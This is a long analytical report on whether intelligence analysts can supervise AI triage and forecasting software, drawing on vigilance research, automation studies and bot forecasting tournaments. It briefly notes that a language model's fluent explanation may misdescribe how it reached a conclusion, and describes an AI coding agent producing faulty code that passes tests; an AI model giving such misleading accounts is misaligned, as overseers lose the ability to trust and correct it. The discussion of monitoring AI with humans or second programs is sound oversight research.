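The software might also save analysts no time. Deloitte warns that AI "could eat up more time than it gives", and points to electronic health records, which saved time for nurses and clerks but made doctors spend longer on documentation. In one federal agency, investigators who were short of time followed up the leads they had found themselves and rarely used the ones software generated. Ars Technica reported on a study in which AI coding agents wrote more code but programmers did not finish more software, because human review absorbed the gains in efficiency, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Analysts who had to check every machine summary against its sources might likewise finish no more work.

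### Delegation as the analyst's job

Several articles in the CIA's journal describe a new kind of job that officers could do by handing work to software. *Emergent Intelligence*, whose lead author, Rachel Grunspan, is a retired CIA officer, sets out three phases. In the first, officers oversee AI systems and verify their output instead of processing data by hand. In the second, the software becomes a collaborator, and officers guide its hypotheses and learn to "ask the right questions". In the third, the software monitors world events and looks for chances to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, strategy and final decisions. Small teams of officers and AI systems act without referring each decision to their superiors.

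The article acknowledges that the plan depends on large advances in AI. Officers are also supposed to become better strategic planners, the opposite of what Bainbridge would predict. The article calls for training in data science, ethics and communication, but it doesn't explain how officers would keep the detailed knowledge they need to evaluate the output once they stopped handling the material themselves. In the port example, an officer could understand machine learning very well and still not know that the clerk complains about every late ship.

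Martin offers a more basic defence. He describes intelligence as decision-makers' delegation of "their senses and sense-making", and the subtitle of his September 2026 article, *Intelligence delegation for intelligence analysis*, extends the idea to the analyst's own work. If a minister can reasonably rely on an analyst without redoing the analysis, an analyst may reasonably rely on software in the same way. Delegation would then be a skill that people can learn, as managers do, rather than a sign of lost control.

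In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, practitioners describe a weakness in the comparison. A minister can ask an analyst why they reached a conclusion. A language model will also answer that question, often fluently, but its answer may not accurately describe how it reached the conclusion. For this reason, the practitioners refuse to let AI replace human judgment in their own work. People's accounts of their reasoning aren't fully reliable either, and the practitioners concede that analysts have often formed judgments by reflex and recorded them badly, but an analyst who misleads a minister can lose their job.

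In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, calls for investments and policy changes to support what he regards as a new form of the craft. He warns that without them the intelligence community may become "obsolete before it knows it". His earlier article, *Agile Analysis* (2023), points out that private firms now intercept signals from space for commercial clients and that private analysts have new tools of their own. If agencies become too slow, policymakers may go elsewhere. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* responds to the same competition differently, arguing that government analysts should offer methodological rigour because others can optimise for speed and scale. A redesigned job would have to provide both speed and rigour, even though rigour takes time.

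*After the Intelligence Cycle* contains the most detailed proposal, which its practitioners sum up as "the system handles scale, the analyst supplies judgment". Software sorts and flags the incoming material. The analyst accepts, challenges or adds context to each flag, and the software permanently records that decision alongside its source. Analysts state their conclusions as probabilities, which the team can later compare with events.

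One measure they suggest is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the analyst gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An analyst who gives an 80% chance that the cargo will land by Friday scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the average over many forecasts is a measure of accuracy. Because nobody can revise the original forecast, analysts can't improve their record with hindsight.

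The software would store every judgment and score it against events, giving analysts far more of the feedback that, in Bainbridge's view, knowledge depends on. This is probably the best argument that the new job could be better than the old one. The practitioners say that scoring makes accuracy measurable but doesn't by itself make anyone more accurate, and they have yet to show long-term results. Scoring also covers only the questions somebody asked. If the software discards the one call about a planned attack, there may be no forecast about the attack to score.

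### Letting software check software

Bainbridge concluded that a person can't properly monitor a system that makes better decisions than they do. One response is to have a second program do the monitoring. Every night, it could reread everything the first program had discarded, which no team of analysts could do, and it wouldn't miss more as the hours passed, as people do.

Deloitte proposed a modest version of this. Analysts are supposed to test their key assumptions, compare rival hypotheses against the evidence and check the quality of their information, but they struggle to find the time. Software could do all of this continuously and alert managers when new evidence did not fit their team's assessment. The analysts would still decide what to do about any problems it found.

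Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, treats "the extent to which human supervision of AI forecasting agents is still necessary" as an open question in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He does not say that supervision is unnecessary, and he is writing about public forecasting questions, but his reasons would apply to some intelligence work. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic; for another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. A person who checked each step would lose most of that speed.

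A second program helps mainly if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the triage software misses 5% of important items and the checker also misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of important items, or one in 400. If both learned from the same old traffic and the smugglers then change their code words, the checker will probably miss the same calls as the triage software, and the combined rate will stay close to 5%. An agency can't tell from the programs' separate error rates whether their errors are independent.

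Developers of forecasting bots already deal with this problem. One included xAI's Grok in a group of models because its errors correlated weakly with the others', according to Metaculus, an online platform that runs forecasting tournaments for bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against a team of professional forecasters, where zero means equal performance. Teams of two to ten strong bots scored around −2, and much larger teams did clearly worse. The differences among the small teams were too noisy to show which size was best. Pooling forecasts also differs from checking for omissions, but the results suggest that adding another program helps only if the program is good.

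Shin's experiment is more direct evidence for machine checking. A second model found all 24 omitted dangers, though it also raised false alerts. Someone has to decide how many false alerts are acceptable, test the checker on cases with known answers, and notice if it stops working. Deloitte observes that hospitals already test diagnostic software against benchmarks, but that a foreign government, unlike a cancer, may well try to deceive an intelligence agency's software. So machine checking could relieve analysts of watching individual items, but they would still be responsible for the checks as a whole. That may be an easier task, since it doesn't require anyone to outperform the software on every item.

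### Whether judgment is still a human strength

Most supporters of delegation assume that people will remain better at judgment. Ratcliffe said that good intelligence will always require good judgment. In 2019, Deloitte made the assumption more explicit by quoting the MIT professor Thomas Malone, who said that a five-year-old had more general intelligence than the most advanced programs. That claim is no longer a sensible basis for designing a job.

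Forecasting tournaments are one of the few ways to test the assumption. People and AI systems answer the same questions about elections, wars, economies and technology, and the organizers score the answers against events. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament drew 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers. A team of ten professional forecasters served as the human benchmark. The bots and the professionals had 99 questions in common, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus used the median of the members' probabilities as a team's forecast on yes-or-no questions.

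The ten best bots scored −1.25 as a team, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the test could not distinguish them from the professionals. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a smaller gap the following season, at 0.26 points per question.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals |
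|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. Wilson stresses that the summer difference was far too small to show that the professionals were ahead. It doesn't prove that the two sides were equal either.

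Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a weaker method. It compared current models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, by extrapolating from superforecaster predictions last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a human team as it was two years ago. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season.

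De Neufville suggests that forecasters often use judgment because a full analysis would take them too long. A program that can quickly look up how often similar events happened in the past has less need for this shortcut. On this view, some of what analysts call judgment is a way of coping with limited time, and it becomes less valuable as analysis gets faster. He still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misuse probability or miss connections, but adds that people do these things too.

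These tournaments test only part of what an analyst does. Someone else has already chosen each question and defined what counts as an answer, whereas an analyst has to notice that the late cargo is worth asking about. Events settle each question within months, most of the relevant information is public, and few of its sources are trying to fool the forecaster. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far its performance falls on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chance of another. Policymakers often ask these, for instance when they want to know what a government would do if they imposed sanctions.

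On well-defined, short-term questions, then, agencies can no longer assume that a person's judgment is better than the software's. This makes it harder to justify having analysts correct every machine forecast, and it strengthens Bainbridge's point about people having to judge a system whose judgment is better than theirs. It has less bearing on Ratcliffe's statement that only people can decide which path to follow, which can be read as a claim about authority. Officials in a democracy answer for their decisions, which a program can't do. But they have little control over a judgment they can't evaluate, even if they take responsibility for it.

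### Five questions that divide the two sides

Bainbridge and the supporters of triage software can agree that there is too much material to read by hand, but they disagree about what will happen to the people who supervise the software. Their disagreement depends on five questions.

1. Can analysts keep watch over software that is nearly always right? The plan in *Emergent Intelligence* relies on officers to verify its output. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do this for long, and advocates of machine checking would rather not ask them to.

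2. Can they take over when the software fails? At most they could take over one port or one source, and only if they know enough about what has been happening there.

3. Will experienced analysts keep their skill? Supporters expect people to improve once they can concentrate on harder problems. Bainbridge expected knowledge that people no longer use to fade, including knowledge that they need for those harder problems.

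4. How will agencies train successors who have never done the work by hand? Deloitte imagines software that recommends courses to analysts according to what they are reading, and some supporters doubt that routine sorting ever taught much. Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would not stick.

5. Do the remedies work at a bearable cost? Practice, testing and slower workflows all take time, and every hour an analyst spends on them has to come out of the hours that the software was supposed to save.

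## Can an analyst keep watch over software that is nearly always right?

An analyst who monitors triage software spends most of the day looking at correct output. Bainbridge thought that even highly motivated people could keep up such a watch for only about half an hour. She took that limit from experiments that began in the 1940s. Later researchers have reproduced the basic result many times, but they still disagree about its cause. The cause matters because some explanations predict serious trouble for an analyst reading intercepts, and others predict much less.

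### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and highly motivated, but they missed more blips the longer a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written for the US Army's tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

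Mackworth built a device like a clock face, with a pointer that moved in single steps. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and people had to report these double steps. Over a two-hour session, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Noyes, in a short history of the research, adds that people took longer to notice the double steps. People did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback and, for a while, with amphetamines.

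Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. By half an hour, then, most of the loss has already happened, and people carry on at a somewhat lower level. Bainbridge overstated the finding, since people can still keep watch after a loss of 10 percent.

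### Why people miss more as time goes on

The most popular explanation, resource theory, is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it, leaving less for later signals. Helton and Russell (2015) defend the theory but concede that its supporters may not have made clear which mental resources they mean or tested it strictly enough. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory qualitative and vague at best.

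Manly and three colleagues (1999) preferred almost the opposite explanation, that watching is so repetitive that people stop thinking about it. They identified absent-minded people with a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether you daydream when you ought to be listening. High scorers have more accidents, but researchers had struggled to find laboratory tasks on which they did worse. Manly's group reversed the usual instructions, so that people pressed a button for every ordinary item and held back when the rare signal appeared. Pressing soon became a habit, and absent-minded people did worse, which seemed to support the idea that mindlessness causes misses.

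*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested this by having 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds they saw a picture of a part, drawn as three dots in a row. In 5% of the pictures the part was faulty, with one of the outer dots too far from the middle one. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part, and the others pressed it for each good part, as in Manly's task. If habit made people mindless, the students who pressed for good parts should have found the work easier and thought about it less.

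Both groups rated the workload as high and reported similar distress, and both worried more about their performance at the end than at the start. Detection fell in both groups, but more in the group with the ordinary instructions. Other students, who spent four minutes sorting playing cards, gave much lower ratings, so the questionnaires could detect an easy task.

This is good evidence that watchers don't just stop paying attention, but weaker evidence that they run out of attention. The students rated the task as hard, but it might have felt hard because they had to keep bringing their wandering minds back to a row of dots. Only 16 students in each group filled in each questionnaire, so the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the groups.

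### A stricter criterion

People may also miss more signals because they become more reluctant to report them. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises while their sensitivity stays the same. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that hit rates alone can't reveal this.

Suppose an analyst checking flagged calls has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion that favours neither answer. They report 84% of the calls that matter and 16% of those that don't. If they then raise the criterion by half a standard deviation, they report 69% of the calls that matter and 7% of the rest. They miss almost twice as many important calls, but can tell the two kinds apart just as well as before. If hits had fallen to 69% while false alarms stayed at 16%, sensitivity would have dropped to 1.5. A supervisor who counted only hits would see the same decline in both cases.

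In many experiments, false alarms fall along with hits. The National Academies' review concluded that the decrement often reflects a stricter criterion, and that sensitivity seems to drop only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast pace or a heavy load on memory. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a task where people judged whether each picture in a stream had stayed on screen for a short or a long time. One picture in ten stayed for the long time. As the task went on, people answered "long" less often, whether or not it was the right answer, and their sensitivity did not measurably change. Participants had to answer every time, so the researchers could distinguish a "short" judgment from a failure to respond. Failures to respond also became more common,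 but they did not explain the shift in criterion.

A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to what an analyst sees. The triage filter in the earlier example passes 19 calls that matter and about 2,000 that don't. An analyst who raised the criterion as above would find 13 of the 19 instead of 16, but would cut false reports from about 320 to about 130. If missed calls and false reports counted equally, the analyst would make the fewest mistakes by being far stricter still and reporting only about one in ten of the calls that matter. A missed warning of an attack does far more harm than a wasted hour, but analysts see many useless items every day and hardly ever see a disaster, so they learn from experience to be strict.

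The same reasoning applies when an analyst judges the software. As it becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer, and a sensible person will want more evidence before deciding that it has made one. This account predicts that supervisors will be less suspicious of better software, even when they are wide awake. It is also more hopeful than the fatigue account in one respect, because an agency might be able to shift analysts' criterion by changing what they see or what it rewards, whereas tired analysts need rest.

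### Attention lapses and tasks that need thought

Both explanations leave out the moments when a person isn't paying attention at all. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley built a model that includes them. They asked people online to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, showing activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, but both varied so much that a single number wasn't enough to tell them apart. People had to estimate the average of the four numbers and press the space bar if it looked malicious. The activity was malicious a fifth of the time.

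In the model, the chance that a person reports malicious activity is

P(report) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − κ) / τ) + λ × g

where λ is the share of the time that the person's attention has lapsed. When they are attending, they compare the average of the numbers, x, with a cutoff, κ. Their estimate of the average contains random error of size τ, and Φ turns the result into a probability. During a lapse they ignore the numbers and guess "malicious" with probability g. A stricter criterion shows up as a higher κ, and poorer sensitivity as a larger τ.

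The researchers compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch, using data from 180 people. Hits fell by about one percentage point, which could have been chance. The cutoff didn't change, and people became slightly better at estimating the average. However, they lapsed 7% of the time instead of 5%, and during lapses they guessed "malicious" 56% of the time instead of 70%. These changes made little difference, since by these figures a person would report an unmistakable attack about 98.5% of the time at the start and 96.9% at the end.

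Other tasks have given different results. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, people judged the position of a mark on a screen, and their detection clearly fell over time. In a similar model, the fall came from a stricter criterion, more lapses and a change in guessing. The results probably differ because judging a position depends on the eye, while averaging numbers depends on thought. Gyles and colleagues note that earlier experiments on thinking tasks gave very inconsistent results, and that detection improved over time in some of them.

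Analysts mostly work with meaning, which is closer to averaging numbers than to watching a pointer. This is a reason to expect vigilance to decline less in someone reading intercepts than in someone watching radar. But a 12-minute test can't show what happens in the third hour of a shift, and an analyst whose software is nearly always right would see errors far less often than one time in five.

### Laboratory watches and real ones

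Some critics think that the laboratory produces much of the decrement. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the usual displays bore people and take away their sense of control, and that real workplaces need not do this. Mackie observed in 1987 that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from the task, which may help them stay attentive. An analyst can stand up, telephone a colleague or read a different file, and the intercepted call will still be there afterwards, unlike the movements of Mackworth's pointer.

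Experiments with simulated drones support the point about control. In 2005, Gunn and colleagues found that people watching for threats to a drone detected fewer of them as a session of about 32 minutes went on. Two years later, Parsons and colleagues let people destroy the threats they spotted with the mouse, and detection no longer declined. If the same holds for analysts, one who reports a bad ranking and sees it change that afternoon should have more reason to keep looking than one whose complaint goes into a queue.

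A busier display can also remove the decline. The National Academies' review describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, with little or no decline. But Jerison found that watching three displays made the decline worse, and nobody had reconciled the two results. Adams's participants also missed many signals throughout, so the absence of a decline does not by itself show that someone is a good monitor. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) go further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, calling perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible.

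*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), published in the *American Intelligence Journal*, tested a task closer to intelligence work. For 40 minutes, 24 people watched lists of internet addresses scroll down a screen. The signal was a new address and port number that exactly matched a pair already in the list. The researchers varied how often the list updated and how many of the updates contained a signal, with six people in each condition.

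| Updates per minute | Share with a signal | Hits in first 10 minutes | Hits in last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 75% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% |

The average hit rate stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%. Each condition had only six people, so the differences between the rates of decline may be due to chance. Pace had a larger and clearer effect than time. People caught 89% of signals on the slow display and 66% on the fast one. But they had only three seconds to respond, much less time than an analyst has when reading a transcript.

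Sawyer and colleagues worry that an adversary could exploit these effects to "hack the human rather than the machine". One who knew roughly what the software flagged could send a flood of harmless messages that resembled harmful ones. The analyst would then have to read faster, and a smaller share of what they read would matter. Both changes reduced detection in the experiment.

*Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) used a task even more like surveillance. Sixteen employees at an American air base watched two simulated video feeds of city traffic junctions for 45 minutes. They looked for 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour among ordinary street life, and one occurred about every two and a half minutes. They detected fewer in the second 15 minutes than in the first, then partly recovered in the third. The decrement can therefore appear in richer,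 more realistic tasks, but it doesn't always follow the steady decline found with Mackworth's clock.

### Two hours with simulated drones

People in these experiments had no software to advise them. Researchers at the University of Central Florida, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere added it in an experiment with 131 psychology students. Each student supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew themselves and, as they passed over targets, sent back pictures for the student to deal with. The researchers kept the pace low, at about two small tasks a minute, to make the students bored and tired.

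The software made recommendations in two of the tasks. In the easier one, the student counted green diamonds among other shapes on a map, and the software suggested a number. In the harder one, the software marked certain tanks as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had to check the marks, but friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in size and in the length of the gun barrel. The student had 30 seconds to accept or change each recommendation for the diamonds and 20 seconds for the tanks. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the others.

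Among students with the poor software, accuracy on the tanks held up fairly well for the first 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour. At its lowest, between 90 and 105 minutes, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level. Students with the better software had a shorter and smaller dip. In the last 15 minutes accuracy returned to its starting level in both groups, probably because the students could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished and made a final effort. Accuracy on the diamonds was erratic in the first hour and mostly steady in the second.

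This timing doesn't fit Mackworth's pattern, in which most of the loss comes in the first half-hour. The final recovery also suggests that the students could still do the task but had been putting less effort into it. The researchers nevertheless defended a version of resource theory, suggesting that even light work slowly drains attention and that extra motivation at the end made up for the shortage. The students' reports fit either view. They felt much less engaged after two hours but no more distressed, and they rated the workload as fairly low. They also let more pictures expire unopened after the first 45 minutes.

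On the tanks, students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, and the drop was steeper with the poor software. Compared with how often the software was right, they relied on it too much at the beginning and too little by the end. On the diamonds there was no clear trend. The researchers had expected tired people to accept more recommendations to save effort. Their explanation is that judging a recommendation is itself a task, so tired people drop it and look only at the picture. So a supervisor's main failing may not always be too much trust. An analyst at the end of a shift might ignore a good ranking and go by habit.

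The experiment has a weakness as a test of monitoring, though, because it scored the student's final decision, and a student who accepted every recommendation without looking would have scored 86.7% with the better software. That group's better results therefore don't show that its members were better at catching the software's mistakes. Even the better software was also not nearly always right, since it was wrong more than once in every eight recommendations. The participants were students with about an hour's training, and each quarter of an hour contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind, which helps explain why the results fluctuated. The experiment does show that boredom can affect decisions well after the first half-hour, even in people who have several things to do.

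### Checks that miss the fault

Vigilance experiments mostly use signals that people can recognise once they look. When software drafts a summary or writes a program, the supervisor may look straight at a fault and miss it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs.

Each person completed six tasks. In two the agent wrote correct code, and in two it wrote faulty code that failed an automatic test, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it wrote faulty code that passed the test, which the researchers called a silent defect. Participants had to run the test before handing in their work and were told in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions. They could also read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

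Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, people left 43 in place. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. An agency that asked its analysts how sure they were of a machine summary would learn little about whether it was right.

Few of the failures came from a lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, people made some check beyond the compulsory test. In 23 cases the checks were general, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 cases people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, people didn't realise what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of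 them. Two more people fixed a defect without a task-specific test.

One of the tasks shows why general checks failed. The program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A person has to ask what could go wrong with this particular program to think of that test.

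An analyst checking a summary of forty calls has a similar problem. They can confirm that it is clear, mentions the right port and agrees with yesterday's summary, and still miss that it left out the customs official's complaint. To catch the omission, they would have to look for the complaint in the original calls, which only someone who knows why it matters would do. Skill also helped in the programming study, where beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So knowledge of the port may help analysts monitor the software more than training in AI tools does.

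The researchers also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task had failed the test, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests scrutiny can fade after a single success, which would be a problem for anyone supervising software that fails once a month.

But the figure of 1 in 11 comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. People who had not yet seen a visible failure fixed 39% of silent defects, so if scrutiny had merely returned to its starting level, the figure would be about four in 11. The lower figure may mean that a success after a failure made people more trusting than they were at the start, or it may be partly chance. Overall, people who had already seen a visible failure fixed 40% of silent defects, about the same as those who had not.

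A different kind of feedback may have worked better. Halfway through, people saw how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They recognised a defect more often when they had evidence of it, though they didn't check more often. Practice could account for some of this, since everyone had also done three more tasks by then.

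The study's conditions differed from those of intelligence work. The tasks were short and had no serious consequences, and some participants said they would have checked more if more had been at stake. The agent was also faulty in four of the six tasks, so the study did not test software that is nearly always right. That makes the results more worrying in one way, because participants missed most silent defects even though defects were common. An analyst whose software errs once in a thousand items would have much less reason to look for them.

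### How much of the discard pile an analyst can check

In all these experiments, the person was shown the signal or the faulty work. But most of machine triage's worst errors end up in the discard pile, where the analyst won't see them without checking. A simple calculation shows how much checking the pile can help.

Suppose 10,000 items arrive each day, and the software discards 9,900 of them. It is very good software, and only one in 1,000 of the items it discards should have gone to an analyst. That still means about ten important items lost each day. The analyst reads 200 discarded items, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is an error is

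1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. On about four days in five, then, the analyst reads 200 items and has no error to find, however alert they are.

Imperfect attention makes the odds slightly worse. With a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion, the analyst would recognise 84% of the errors they saw, so their daily chance of catching one would fall to about 15%. They would also wrongly flag about 32 harmless items a day. After the rise in criterion described earlier, the chance would be about 13%, with 13 false reports a day. The vigilance decrement hardly matters compared with the size of the pile. Even an analyst who never tired would miss nearly all of the day's ten lost items, because they would never open them.

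To have a 95% chance of coming across at least one error on a given day, the analyst would have to read about 2,600 discarded items. At a minute each, that would take more than 40 hours and typically turn up only two or three of the ten errors.

A small daily sample can help estimate how often the software goes wrong, though one day's result is imprecise. If the analyst finds no errors in 200 items, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level, and the software would then be losing almost 150 important items a day. The estimate improves as the samples add up. Over 20 working days, the analyst would read 4,000 discarded items and could expect to find about four errors. If the error rate doubled, they could expect about eight, so a doubling might begin to show after a month or so.

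A month is too long if the cargo lands on Thursday. A random sample is also bad at finding a failure confined to one place. Suppose the software normally discards 50 calls from the port, and the smugglers change their code words so that it now discards their calls too. A sample of 200 from all the discarded calls would contain, on average, one from the port. Reading all the discarded port calls would take an analyst less than an hour and would probably reveal the change that day. But the analyst would need a reason to choose the port, and the software's output would not provide one.

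## Can an analyst take over a problem the software has been handling?

The analyst may eventually have a reason to look at the port, such as a source reporting that the cargo has sailed when none of the flagged calls mentioned it. The analyst must then follow the port without the software's help. This takes skill, such as knowing the language and how to weigh a source. It also takes current knowledge of who has been talking to whom this month, which explanations are still open and what should happen next.

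Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity is a loss of current knowledge, so it can affect someone whose skill is intact. An experienced analyst who returns from a month's leave is as skilled as before, but their knowledge of the port is a month old. They know this, and will probably spend the first morning asking colleagues what they missed. An analyst who has read machine summaries of the port all month may have equally large gaps without knowing it.

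*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must understand the situation well enough to do so safely. Error detection means spotting bad output and deciding whether to overrule it. Synergy means relying on the AI when it is right and stepping in when it is wrong, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone. The paper ranks handover as the least demanding of the three. That seems right for a system that stops or alerts the analyst when it reaches its limit. Triage software may do neither, so the analyst has to detect the error before taking over, and needs current knowledge to do both.

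### Slower decisions after a failure

Psychologists call this current knowledge "situation awareness". They can measure it by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking people what is going on.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave students a navigation task and an expert system (a program that reasons from rules) to help with it. They varied how much control the students kept. At low levels of automation, the software offers options and the person chooses. At higher levels, the software acts unless the person objects, and at the highest it decides alone.

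When the expert system failed, students with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Awareness and performance after the failure both tended to be worse when the software had been doing more of the task. The students' workload ratings showed no such trend, so the students may have hardly noticed any change.

Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including lost skill, poor vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that the students had watched decisions without making them. This would explain why the problem appeared within an experiment, which is too short for much skill to fade. It also suggests that an analyst could read a whole summary attentively and still learn less about the port than they would by sorting the calls.

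Endsley later described an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators' awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. Bainbridge had made a similar point about operators' lack of practice.

But awareness doesn't always fall. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber compared several levels of automation in a task where the situation kept changing. Awareness tended to rise with automation, and performance after a failure hardly depended on it. Software that takes over part of a job can free people to look at the rest of it. An analyst who has time to read only six of forty calls might understand the port better from a summary of all forty.

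### Eighteen experiments compared

Single experiments gave such different answers that researchers tried combining them. In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). They describe the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). More automation helps while the software works and does more damage when it fails. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

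The experiments measured performance in too many different ways to average directly, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the software from least to most automated, and then ranked them again by how well people did. They treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. In its simplest form it is

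τ = (C − D) / N

where N is the number of pairs of versions, C is the number of pairs in which the more automated version did better, and D is the number in which it did worse. A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the software worked | 16 | 0.51 |
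| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of automation is clearer than the harm. In five of the nine experiments on breakdowns, people did worse after more automation. Three found practically no relationship, and in one people did better. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and was unaffected in four. Because tau uses only rankings, it doesn't show whether the people who did worse were two seconds or two minutes slower.

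The researchers then looked for the point at which the harm becomes serious. They divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Six of the experiments compared software that only helped people understand a situation with software that also helped them choose what to do. In these six, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggested that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose an action themselves, and recommended keeping people involved in decisions wherever it matters that they can take over.

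The figure of −0.90 rests on only two experiments, because the other four did not test people after a breakdown. The idea that choosing helps people remember is plausible and fits the explanation that Endsley and Kiris preferred, but the boundary between the stages needs more evidence.

A software-ranked list of calls belongs to the first stage and a summary to the second, so if the boundary is real, both lie on the safer side. The software that the CIA plans to use for drafting key judgments is harder to place. It doesn't choose an action as an autopilot does, but it would propose a conclusion, and deciding what to conclude is an analyst's main decision. An analyst who edits a draft may never have to decide between the storm and the sanctions for themselves.

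Machine triage may also be less safe than its place in the first stage implies. The experiments on breakdowns measured how well people did the task by hand after the software stopped supporting them. But triage software can fail while it keeps running, so an analyst may not know they need to take over.

### Nuclear crews at work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they examined who took part in the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Only four experiments used anyone but students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the predicted pattern in these four. They remarked that removing them would presumably make the meta-analysis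 better at predicting how students perform on tasks they can learn in a few hours.

This is a good reason not to assume that the results hold for professionals, but it is much weaker evidence that professionals are unaffected. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so both could easily have missed a real effect.
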